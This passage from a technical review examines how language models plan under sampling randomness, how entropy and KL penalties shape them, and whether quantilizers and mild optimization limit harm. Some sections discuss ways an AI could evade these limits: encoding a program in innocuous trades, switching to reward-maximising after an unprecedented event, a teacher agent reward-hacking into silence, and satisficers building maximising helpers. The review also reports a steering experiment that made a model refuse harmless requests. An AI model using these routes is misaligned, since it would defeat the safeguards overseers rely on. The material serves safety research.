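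Shanahan and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the possible objects at all. It could hold several candidates, as Haiku holds "rabbit" and "habit", or work out each answer when the question comes. They also note that letting the model write the object down in hidden notes is an easy way to make it actually choose one. Once the sampler has drawn the name and the program has stored it, every later answer can depend on it.

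*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a reduced version of the game into a web application that teaches students how language models work. It compares the model's behaviour to a variant described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which nobody picks an object beforehand and it emerges from the questions.

### Drawing the randomness before the plan

If a network committed fully to "rabbit" at the line break, every line it wrote from that prompt would end in "rabbit". To give varied answers, a model must therefore either leave its plan open until the drawn words settle it, or receive random input before it starts to plan.

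*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options on small invented tasks. One task, the sibling task, resembles writing the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last. In the task, each of several parents has its own set of children. The model is trained on examples that list two children followed by their parent, and then has to produce new ones. Its score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another.

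The natural method is to choose a parent, choose two of its children, and write the parent last. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-word training steers a model away from this method. When the model has to predict the parent, both children are already in the text, so it can look up the parent they share. This shortcut predicts the parent perfectly but doesn't teach the model to choose a parent in advance. The model then has to learn separately which children can follow which. With 10 parents that have 50 children each, it has to learn about 25,000 pairs, compared with 500 parent-child links for the natural method.

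Training a model with 2 billion parameters to predict all the tokens at once, as well as one at a time, raised its score nearly fivefold. This fits the paper's argument, because a model that has to predict the parent without seeing the children can't use the shortcut.

The sibling task may require less advance planning than they suggest, though. If each child has only one parent, a model can draw the first child freely, look up its parent, and then draw another of that parent's children. It has to work out the parent before writing it, but not before the first draw. Another of their tasks asks for three points that are all connected to one another, and a second point chosen without looking ahead can make a correct third one impossible.

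Nagarajan and colleagues supplied randomness in advance by putting an unrelated string of random characters in front of each training example. After training, they gave the model new random strings and used greedy decoding. The model still produced varied and correct answers, and longer strings led to higher scores. At any temperature, the model did at least as well with a random string as without one.

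Their explanation is that sampling at the output makes the network do more work. To give the right probability to every possible first word, it has to track many plans at once and combine what they imply. A random policy has the same burden under the soft Bellman equation. With a random prefix, the network may be able to pick one plan and compute only the words that plan needs. Blondel and colleagues proved that a next-word model can in principle match any distribution over whole responses, so the prefix's advantage would be easier learning or computation.

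Nagarajan and colleagues present this as speculation, and they didn't examine the network's activations to see how many plans it carries. They also don't understand how meaningless strings produce useful variety. A model trained this way might learn to treat parts of the string as instructions for choosing a parent, but nothing in the training data indicates which parts to use.

The comparison with ordinary sampling has weaknesses too. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, sampled from only the 50 most probable tokens (top-K sampling). In the two tasks with more than 50 possible tokens, including the sibling task, random prefixes beat ordinary sampling only when this filter was on. The filter may have blocked much of the variety that ordinary sampling could otherwise have produced. The larger model had no such filter, but without random prefixes it kept producing the same few outputs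 at any temperature, which made it a weak baseline. All the tasks are also tiny, random prefixes require special training, and nobody yet knows how well they would work on realistic text.

Even so, the result with greedy choice suggests that measuring randomness at the output can miss randomness introduced earlier. Given a different random prefix each time, a model that always picks its most likely token could put nearly all its probability on that token at every step and still write something different each time.

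### A random number in the middle of the network

*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) builds the early draw into the network. Fleuret's example is a model that writes film reviews, half positive and half negative. An ordinary model never chooses between the two. It draws a few words, infers from them which kind of review it is probably writing, and continues with that kind.

A simpler case shows what this inference involves. Suppose that a hidden coin flip decides whether a text consists mostly of 1s or mostly of 0s, and that each digit has a 10% chance of being the wrong one. A model given the result of the flip can assign the more common digit a probability of 90% every time. Without the result, the model has to infer it from the digits so far, so it gives the digit 1 a probability of 50% at the start, 82% after a single 1, and 89% after two. If the next digit were a 0, the probability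 would fall back to 82%.

Both models produce the same texts equally often, but the one without the coin has to keep revising its estimate. Fleuret argues that this takes more capacity and lets a few bad tokens send the text off course. Its predictions also settle as digits accumulate, which resembles what Yan and colleagues think happens to a model's plan as its own text fills the context.

The Free Transformer receives a random number at each token, halfway through its layers. There are 65,536 possible numbers, all equally likely. During training, an additional part of the network reads the whole training text and selects numbers that fit it. A penalty limits how much information the numbers can carry. Without the penalty, this part could copy the entire text into the numbers and leave the rest of the network with nothing to learn.

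Fleuret tested the idea on strings of underscores in which one letter appears eight times in a row at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered as noise. When the random numbers could carry almost no information, the model behaved like an ordinary one. When they could carry more, they encoded the position of the letters. Fleuret then generated several strings from the same random numbers, and the letters landed in almost the same place each time. So the numbers had fixed the letters' position before the model wrote the first character. With a still higher limit on information, the numbers also encoded the noise, and at the highest setting they encoded the whole string and the model's output went wrong.

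This is more direct evidence than the results with random prefixes because it shows which decision has moved to the earlier draw, but it comes from a toy problem. Fleuret also trained models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters that scored better than ordinary ones on several benchmarks, but those scores don't show what the random numbers decide in real text or whether the later layers plan differently after receiving them.

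### Looking ahead before the draw

Another approach keeps the random draw at the output but gives the network more time to plan before it. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues describe one such method, latent lookahead, in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). At selected points in the text, before choosing its next token, the model feeds its own activations back in as additional input for a fixed number of steps. Training compares these hidden steps with the tokens that come next, so each step learns to predict a little further ahead.

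Each hidden step can use information from all the others, including those that stand for later tokens, so the model can revise its prediction for the next token based on where the text seems to be heading. The sampler draws the token only after this revision. Noci and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed ordinary next-word training on mazes, Sudoku and a logic test.

Unlike the Free Transformer, the lookahead contains no randomness, so the same text always produces the same result. That suits Sudoku, which normally has a single solution. When a prompt has many good continuations, the hidden steps may still have to represent several of them at once, because the network cannot determine which one the sampler will pick.

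## Do entropy bonuses and KL penalties change the internal computation?

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties can change a network's internal computation because training adjusts every layer in response to them. It is unknown whether they change its planning. A network can satisfy much of both objectives by adjusting its confidence near the output, and the studies that found deeper changes did not measure planning.

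An entropy bonus or KL penalty could change a network's confidence, its representations, or its planning. Confidence has changed if the gaps between the logits have grown or shrunk, and representations have changed if the same input now produces different activations. Planning has changed only if the network now uses future words or game moves differently when choosing the next one, and showing that requires a causal intervention.

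### How a penalty on the output reaches the first layer

For each weight in the network, the training program calculates how much the objective would change if that weight were slightly larger. This quantity is the weight's gradient. The program starts at the logits and works backwards through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. For an entropy bonus, the gradient at the logit of option i is

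−pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)

where H is the entropy. With probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the bonus pushes the top logit down at a rate of 0.28 and each of the others up at 0.14. The program multiplies these numbers by the weight of the bonus and passes them back, so even a weight in the first layer moves if it affects the gaps between the logits.

For a KL penalty of strength λ, the gradient of the penalty at each logit is

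λ pᵢ (log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − KL)

where q is the reference model's distribution. This is zero when the two models agree. Reinforcement learning usually starts from the reference model itself, so the penalty does nothing at first and begins to pull only once the reward has moved the output.

A network can respond to an entropy bonus by changing only its final layer, which can raise the entropy in every context by shrinking all the logits by the same factor. The reward also discourages changes that damage planning, because losing a good plan lowers the reward far more than becoming slightly less confident between two nearly equal moves. But training updates every weight that has a gradient, so the early layers will probably change somewhat even when they don't need to.

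With a KL penalty, too, the network still has to work out which answers are good. As Tan and Hong (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, the best policy under this penalty has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, with the reference model as the default and λ as the temperature.

Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy is right 99.96% of the time at a λ of 0.1, but only 23% of the time at a λ of 1. Even at a λ of 1, a network that follows the best policy must distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

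### A confidence control in the last layer

Some language models have a mechanism that adjusts confidence without changing much else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, a small group of units in the last layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights but barely affect any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons must be useful.

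Entropy neurons work through normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size just before the network computes its logits. The final grid of weights passes on almost nothing from certain directions in the activations, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so their output has almost no direct effect on the logits. But it makes the activations larger overall, which causes normalisation to shrink everything else.

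Suppose the useful part of the activations has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is then 5, so after normalisation the useful part is three fifths of its former size. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the probabilities go from 67%, 24% and 9% to 54%, 30% and 16%. The neuron has in effect raised the temperature from 1 to 1.67, which leaves the ranking the same.

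Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing neurons at their average activity and measuring the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a large part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in several model families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

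Entropy neurons respond to context. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, the model became very confident during the second copy. Holding one entropy neuron at its earlier level made the model even more confident, cutting the entropy by up to 70%. The neuron had been limiting the loss from a confident mistake. Its activity depended on attention heads in earlier layers that detect repetition. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activity fell almost to its normal level.

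So a network can set its confidence in its late layers and still base it on what earlier layers have computed. Training with an entropy bonus could adjust this mechanism to spread probability where a bad sample does little harm, without changing any plan. But Stolfo and colleagues studied pretrained models, so they did not test whether a bonus has this effect.

A few neurons do not account for all of a model's uncertainty. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium, which lowered the entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. This confirms that these neurons mainly affect confidence, but most of the entropy comes from other parts of the network. Stolfo and colleagues describe one other group of neurons, which moves the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each word. Those neurons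 change some logits more than others, so they can alter the ranking.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether entropy neurons explain why fine-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. In Llama and Mistral models, they found largely the same entropy neurons before and after fine-tuning, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. But they compared what each neuron adds when it is active, not how active it is. Fine-tuning could make earlier layers activate the same neurons more strongly, which their comparison would not detect.

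### Label smoothing and the layer before the output

The clearest evidence that training a network to be less confident can change its representations comes from image classifiers. Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly uncertain targets. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. To match this target exactly, the network must make the correct logit about 4.5 higher than the others, which must all be equal. With ordinary targets of 100% and 0%, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

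*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examined activations in the penultimate layer, which feeds directly into the logits. Images of the same class formed broad clusters in networks trained without label smoothing, and tight clusters at equal distances from one another in networks trained with it. Without smoothing, some poodle images were closer than others to the class for tench, a fish. Smoothing almost erased those differences, even though accuracy was about the same in most of the paper's comparisons.

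The erased information is useful for training a small network to imitate a larger one. Müller and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its imitator had an error rate of 0.74%. Label smoothing lowered the large network's error rate to 0.59% but raised its imitator's to 0.91%, because the large network's outputs no longer showed which wrong answers were nearly right.

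Müller and colleagues also compared smoothing with raising the temperature after training. Their measure was calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy:

| Task | No adjustment | Higher temperature | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of small image | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

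Raising the temperature and label smoothing bring confidence closer to accuracy by similar amounts, but only label smoothing changes the network's activations, rearranging those in the penultimate layer. One therefore cannot tell from calibration alone which method was used.

This change is still very near the output. The logits are a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so a loss that is lowest when the wrong logits are equal almost forces the activations into equally spaced clusters. Smoothing also did more than remove detail. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but argues that smoothing also pushes similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), smoothing on handwritten digits produced penultimate neurons that mostly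 responded to one digit each.

An entropy bonus may not have the same effect as label smoothing, which pulls all the wrong options towards the same probability. The soft-optimal policy gives a slightly bad move more probability than a terrible one, so training with an entropy bonus should favor keeping the differences that smoothing erases. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps wrong answers that earn equal rewards in the same proportions as the reference model. None of these experiments could have detected a change in planning, because an image classifier makes only one decision.

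### Recurring phrases as a blueprint

Language models fine-tuned on human feedback become more confident in a way that multiplying the logits by a single factor can't explain. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared these models with their base models. When the fine-tuned models continued their own text, they gave the top token an average probability of nearly 90%, while the base models stayed well below 70%. On text written by people, the fine-tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor to sharpen the predictions would have made the models more certain on both kinds of text.

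The fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and remained worse after further training on that kind of text. They also ranked more wrong words above the right one, so their ranking of words had changed as well as their confidence.

Li and colleagues then drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that base and fine-tuned models used a similar variety of short phrases overall. They then aligned the answers with a tool biologists use to compare genetic sequences. About a quarter of a fine-tuned model's answers to a prompt shared a passage roughly a sentence long. Many answers contained the same passages in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such structure.

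Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and propose that they act as a blueprint. They argue that an agent can't plan if its actions have no effect on what happens next, and that a base model's own samples vary so much that it has little control over where a long answer goes. A model trained to produce good long answers may therefore learn to reduce this randomness so that it can make longer plans. It would do this by steering towards passages that it can continue reliably and leaving the randomness to places where it does less harm.

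The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for the phrases. Li and colleagues trained probes on layer 28 of a 32-layer model to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes did better on the fine-tuned model's text than on the base model's. But the fine-tuned model's text is easier to predict, as Li and colleagues say, and a probe will do well on a stock phrase whether or not the model planned it.

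Reinforcement learning could also produce anchor spans without a blueprint. If answers with a certain opening tend to score well, each update makes that opening more probable, and the same phrases appear in more of the model's answers. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could suppress the network's internal representation of a later anchor span and check whether the words leading up to it change. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

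Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of a penalty, because fine-tuning changes the examples, the reward and the training method together. A KL penalty would normally work against anchor spans, because the base model's answers are more varied.

### Why entropy falls during reasoning training

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code makes language models even more certain. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

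The two were so closely linked that one formula fitted all the runs:

R = b − a · exp(H)

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of options the model is choosing among. An entropy of 0.83, for example, corresponds to about 2.3 equally likely options. When the entropy reaches zero, one option remains and accuracy can't rise above b − a. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

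Entropy fell in these runs because the tokens that were already probable usually led to better answers. An update raises a token's logit in proportion to how much better than average the answer scored. This lowers entropy if the token was already probable and raises it if the token was rare.

The formula describes a change in confidence and can't show what happened inside the network. Scaling up the logits alone would make sampled answers more accurate but leave greedy answers unchanged. So if greedy accuracy rose, training must have changed more than the scale of the logits, but the cause could be better recall or a better method rather than better planning.

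### What happens when training resists the fall

Entropy bonuses, the obvious way to keep a model's choices varied, often fail in this kind of training. Cui and colleagues report that the usual entropy regularisation was ineffective. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), a bonus raised entropy, but entropy then spiked after step 1,500. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that performance improves as entropy rises from a very low level, then declines if it goes too high.

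KL penalties also have a mixed record. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that they preserve entropy, but leaves the penalty out of its own training because other work found that it had a negligible or harmful effect on reasoning tasks.

Cui and colleagues had more success with a narrower penalty. Their method applies a KL penalty to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, which limits how far an update can change those tokens' probabilities. According to *Recipe* (2025), their guide in the documentation of the training library verl, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training after entropy there had levelled off. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The models' answers also grew longer.

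This suggests that a penalty can change the internal computation indirectly. A model that keeps trying unusual approaches learns from solutions that a more certain model would never sample. Training that rewards randomness could then produce a network that does more computation internally. The longer answers don't show that this happened, though, because the model may be doing more of its planning in the written text.

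Experiments in small games partly support the idea that penalties matter mainly because they keep a learner exploring. *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) tested an entropy bonus and a KL penalty that kept each new policy close to the previous one, across more than 500,000 training runs. Either could partly replace the other, but agents needed at least one of them to solve the tasks. The study measured only the agents' scores, not their internal computation.

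A model's entropy is a poor guide to what it has learned. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy almost to zero early on, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of math problems with greedy decoding. Across the methods tested, the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by either measure of accuracy. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, the method that led to the longest answers ended with an entropy of 0.17, half that of ordinary training.

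Entropy can also depend on the update rule, which in many training programs caps how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy rose without the cap on increases and fell without the cap on decreases. Two models may therefore differ in entropy even if neither was trained with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

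### How much of the network changes

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model's weights in a fairly simple way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the largest rank-1 part of the change to each weight matrix. A rank-1 change responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. This part alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. *the path not taken*, a research team's account of its own work, describes the updates as apparently sparse, with little rotation of the main directions in the weights.

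A simple change to the weights can still have a large effect on planning. In the chess network Leela, Jenner and colleagues greatly reduced the probability of the right move in some puzzles by setting one internal number to zero. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mainly helps a model choose between plans it could already form, which might not require changing the weights much either. We therefore can't tell from the size of the update whether training changed the model's planning or only its confidence.

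Du and colleagues' comparisons of activations are more informative because they show that fine-tuning changes some representations but not others. Base and fine-tuned models stored facts in nearly the same places. They also represented the truth of a statement in much the same way, so a pattern taken from the base model could flip a fine-tuned model's true-or-false answers.

Refusal was different. The fine-tuned Llama model refused every harmless request when Du and colleagues added its own refusal pattern to its activations, and 8% of them when they added the base model's pattern. Developers use examples and rewards to train models directly to refuse harmful requests, so this result doesn't show that a penalty on the output distribution would have a comparable effect on planning.

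### A model that sets its own temperature

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model control the randomness of its own sampling. They attached a small network to the model's last layer. Before each token, this network uses the model's final activations to decide whether to keep the current temperature or draw a new one. The sampler then draws the token at that temperature. If the answer is correct, training reinforces the choices of both tokens and temperatures.

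The temperatures were higher during uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower for arithmetic, recalled facts and final answers. So the final activations contain enough information to tell, at least roughly, where a random draw is useful and where it is likely to cause errors.

The method improved results slightly. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 39.7% for the best alternative. With eight attempts at each problem, it solved an average of 73.5% across three benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for the next best method. Two of those three benchmarks are small, so this lead amounts to only two more problems out of 30, two out of 40 and six out of 500.

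This design changes the randomness at the very end of the computation. Zhou and colleagues train the two parts in turn, and the updates for the temperature choice change only the small extra network. The language model's layers may still adapt, because they learn from text sampled at those temperatures. But the temperatures themselves aren't evidence of a plan. The extra network reads the same activations that the language model uses to compute its logits, so it might only be estimating how close the leading options are.

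## Is a mild output enough if the planning behind it is not mild?

A mild output is enough when the options come from a trusted source and a separate, working sampler draws from them. The limit on harm then holds however hard the planner searches. A mild output may not be enough when a network has only learned to give mild outputs, or when someone can later change the sampler.

### How a quantilizer limits harm

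Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The quantilizer is meant to make such side effects unlikely even when nobody has listed them.

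A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It also needs a fraction q and a utility function that ranks the actions. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, then draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. When q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only among actions the trusted source might take.

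Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Every action that the quantilizer keeps has its probability divided by q, and every other action drops to zero. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its share.) So for every action,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

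Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000 draws. The risk is that high only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to rank, the risk stays at one in a million.

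The designers don't need to know what the harms are, because the bound holds for every possible c. No rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, the bound would fail if that action were the only harmful one. Within that limit, a rule maximizes expected utility by making the top actions 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

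### Many small choices

The bound applies to one draw, and most tasks involve many. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1, the base picks each one independently and uniformly at random, and higher numbers score better. If q is 1/8, quantilizing the pair as a whole makes no pair more than 8 times as likely as it is under the base. Quantilizing each number separately always gives two numbers above 0.875. The base produces such a pair only 1 time in 64 on average, so if only those pairs are harmful, the expected harm is 64 times what it is under the base.

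With n separate draws, quantilizing can multiply an outcome's probability by up to (1/q)ⁿ. At q = 0.01, three draws allow a factor of a million, which could make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. If a language model quantilizes each token with q = 0.5, the factor for a 100-token answer can reach about 10³⁰, so a mild choice at every token guarantees almost nothing about the whole answer.

The factor stays at 1/q if each step does its own harm and the harms add up. But harm can also come from the pattern of steps. For example, an AI could buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs them as a program. Each trade is as ordinary as a coin flip, but together they could encode any program of that length.

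*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) takes the assumption that harms add up and extends it to Markov decision processes, a standard model of tasks with many steps. Kosoy gives an efficient algorithm for finding the quantilized policy and concludes that this is not qualitatively harder than finding the best policy. It may not be much easier either, so a mild policy could take about as much planning as an unrestrained one.

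### Why the planner may not matter

The best reason to think a mild output is enough is that the proof doesn't depend on how the planner ranks the actions. The planner might search a billion futures, apply a rule of thumb, or even put the most harmful actions first on purpose. In the example above, the risk of disaster would still be at most one in 10,000, provided that the planner can't influence the base distribution or the draw.

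Best-of-n sampling gives the same protection. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Drawing 100 answers and returning the best therefore raises a one-in-a-million risk to at most one in 10,000, however the reward model scores them. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer in roughly this way, with a language model as the base. It also notes that drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation and that a language model may not be a safe source of options.

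If a developer asks the model to write as a good person with a certain task, the model might write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Sampling more answers to get better ones will also produce rarer kinds of author, perhaps including a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist. If 1% of the base distribution consists of harmful answers that rank above all the others, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 will give a harmful answer every time, even though its bound on expected harm still holds.

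The bound can also be useless when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. Suppose that half of the base's actions do 1,000 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 1,000 units of unforeseen harm, so that they cancel out on average. A quantilizer with a q of one half might keep only the harmful half. Its expected harm is then 1,000, which is twice the base's 500 and still within the bound, but none of the good remains to offset it. Carey proved more generally in 2019 that if the ranking can miss unlimited benefits as well as harms, only copying the base has a guarantee.

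### When a network only learns to be mild

A sampler outside the network enforces the cap on each action. A network that has learned to imitate a quantilizer has no such cap, and it may imitate badly in situations that were rare in training. Suppose it behaves correctly except in one situation in 1,000, where it takes its top-ranked action. If that action is disastrous, the risk is about one in 1,000, ten times the bound.

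*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested imitations of this kind in three games where the agent's score differed from the real aim. One game, Hopper, scored a simulated robot on how far it leaned forward, while the aim was to hop forward without falling. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Carey then trained networks to copy only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

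These networks achieved more of the real aim than the maximising agents in all three games. The Hopper network with a q of 0.01 also did substantially better than a network that copied every demonstration, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying network. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game to which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the networks were trained on only a sample of the base distribution and only approximated the rule.

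Carey did the selection by filtering the demonstrations before the networks were trained. The Hopper networks had two layers of 20 units and learned to copy moves, so they may have done hardly any planning.

If a network plans thoroughly, changing the sampler may restore its full ability. Suppose a network scores every action by its expected utility and a separate program draws from the top 1%. Switching to greedy choice would turn this system into a maximiser, and the risk of a top-ranked disaster would rise from at most one in 10,000 to a certainty. If the network instead outputs the quantilizer's probabilities directly, greedy choice would take whichever of the top 1% is most common in the base distribution, which may be quite an ordinary action. But the network must still have separated the top 1% from the rest, and further training might make use of that.

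### What a KL penalty leaves open

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers. The nearest common tool is the KL penalty, which limits the average change in log-probability from the base, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base. But a policy with a small KL divergence from the base can still make a particular action vastly more likely. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to one in 100 requires a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with that divergence couldn't make any event more than 1.16 times as likely.

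Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when this becomes a serious problem. They treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose that errors above a size t have a base probability of 1/t³ in one case (a heavy tail) and e⁻ᵗ in another (a light tail). A policy could raise its average reward by about 10 in either of these ways:

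| Size of error | Raised to a probability of | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors grow. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. With light tails and errors that are independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy more and more useful.

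They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Even when they deliberately searched for high-scoring text, they found little to exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But they searched a tiny share of all possible texts, and they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true utility.

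They also analysed drawing at random from all outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed, independent errors, the average utility falls back to that of the base as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better or worse than its base.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine a different weakness. The reference model in a KL penalty usually imitates people, and an imitator can't rule out everything those people would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, even though the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

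The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every possible program, and more to shorter ones. When an unprecedented event occurs, the imitator has no evidence about how people respond to it. In one short program, people behave normally until the event and maximise the reward from then on, so the imitator has to give that behaviour some probability. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then switch to maximising. The KL divergence added by the switch depends on how long a description the event and the goal require, not on how long the agent goes on maximising. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because new simple events keep occurring.

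Their experiment shows a milder version of this. A language model, Mixtral, played a student, and an agent played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured against Mixtral. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward program scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once a few silent turns are in the transcript, Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

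With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. Another language model rated the original Mixtral teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and in 89% with the 20-nat agent. If the silent pattern used exactly 10 nats, an ordinary draw would follow it about one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

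They didn't examine the agent's activations, and the agent may not have planned its silence, since the search could have happened entirely during training. Mild planning inside the network would not necessarily have prevented this result, so measuring internal planning can't replace a limit on the output.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates gives that action. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. If the person would never take an action, the imitator will very probably give it zero probability, in which case any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must also give it zero. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

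### Mild goals and maximising helpers

Research on mild optimization began with a simpler idea, the satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, objects that a satisficer may have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser, which always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. Because a satisficer sometimes takes a decision with lower expected utility, becoming a maximiser nearly always raises expected utility, and a plan to do so will usually pass the threshold.

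Some readers replied that a satisficer would be indifferent between this plan and any other that meets the threshold. That is fair but not very reassuring, because the definition then doesn't determine which plan the agent picks. A more practical danger, raised in another reply, is that an easy way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may then continue after the threshold is reached.

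A quantilizer partly addresses this objection, because its cap on the probability of each action also applies to building a maximiser. This helps only if building a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. If that distribution models people who write software, starting a program that optimises something could be fairly ordinary.

*Mild optimization*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, asks for more than a mild choice of action. According to the essay, a system that looks like a mild satisficer is only sure to stay mild if fixed, known algorithms that never maximise carry out every step of its thinking, and if it builds no computation "more complicated than a pocket calculator". The aim is mildness that survives when a system changes itself or creates another one. The essay describes the quantilizer as possible progress towards this, because it narrows the range of outcomes only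 so far and doesn't aim at one particular outcome within the top 1%.

Current language models do not come close to meeting Arbital's condition. Their planning takes place in learned weights that researchers only partly understand, and many of them routinely write and run programs.

### Can training make the planner mild?

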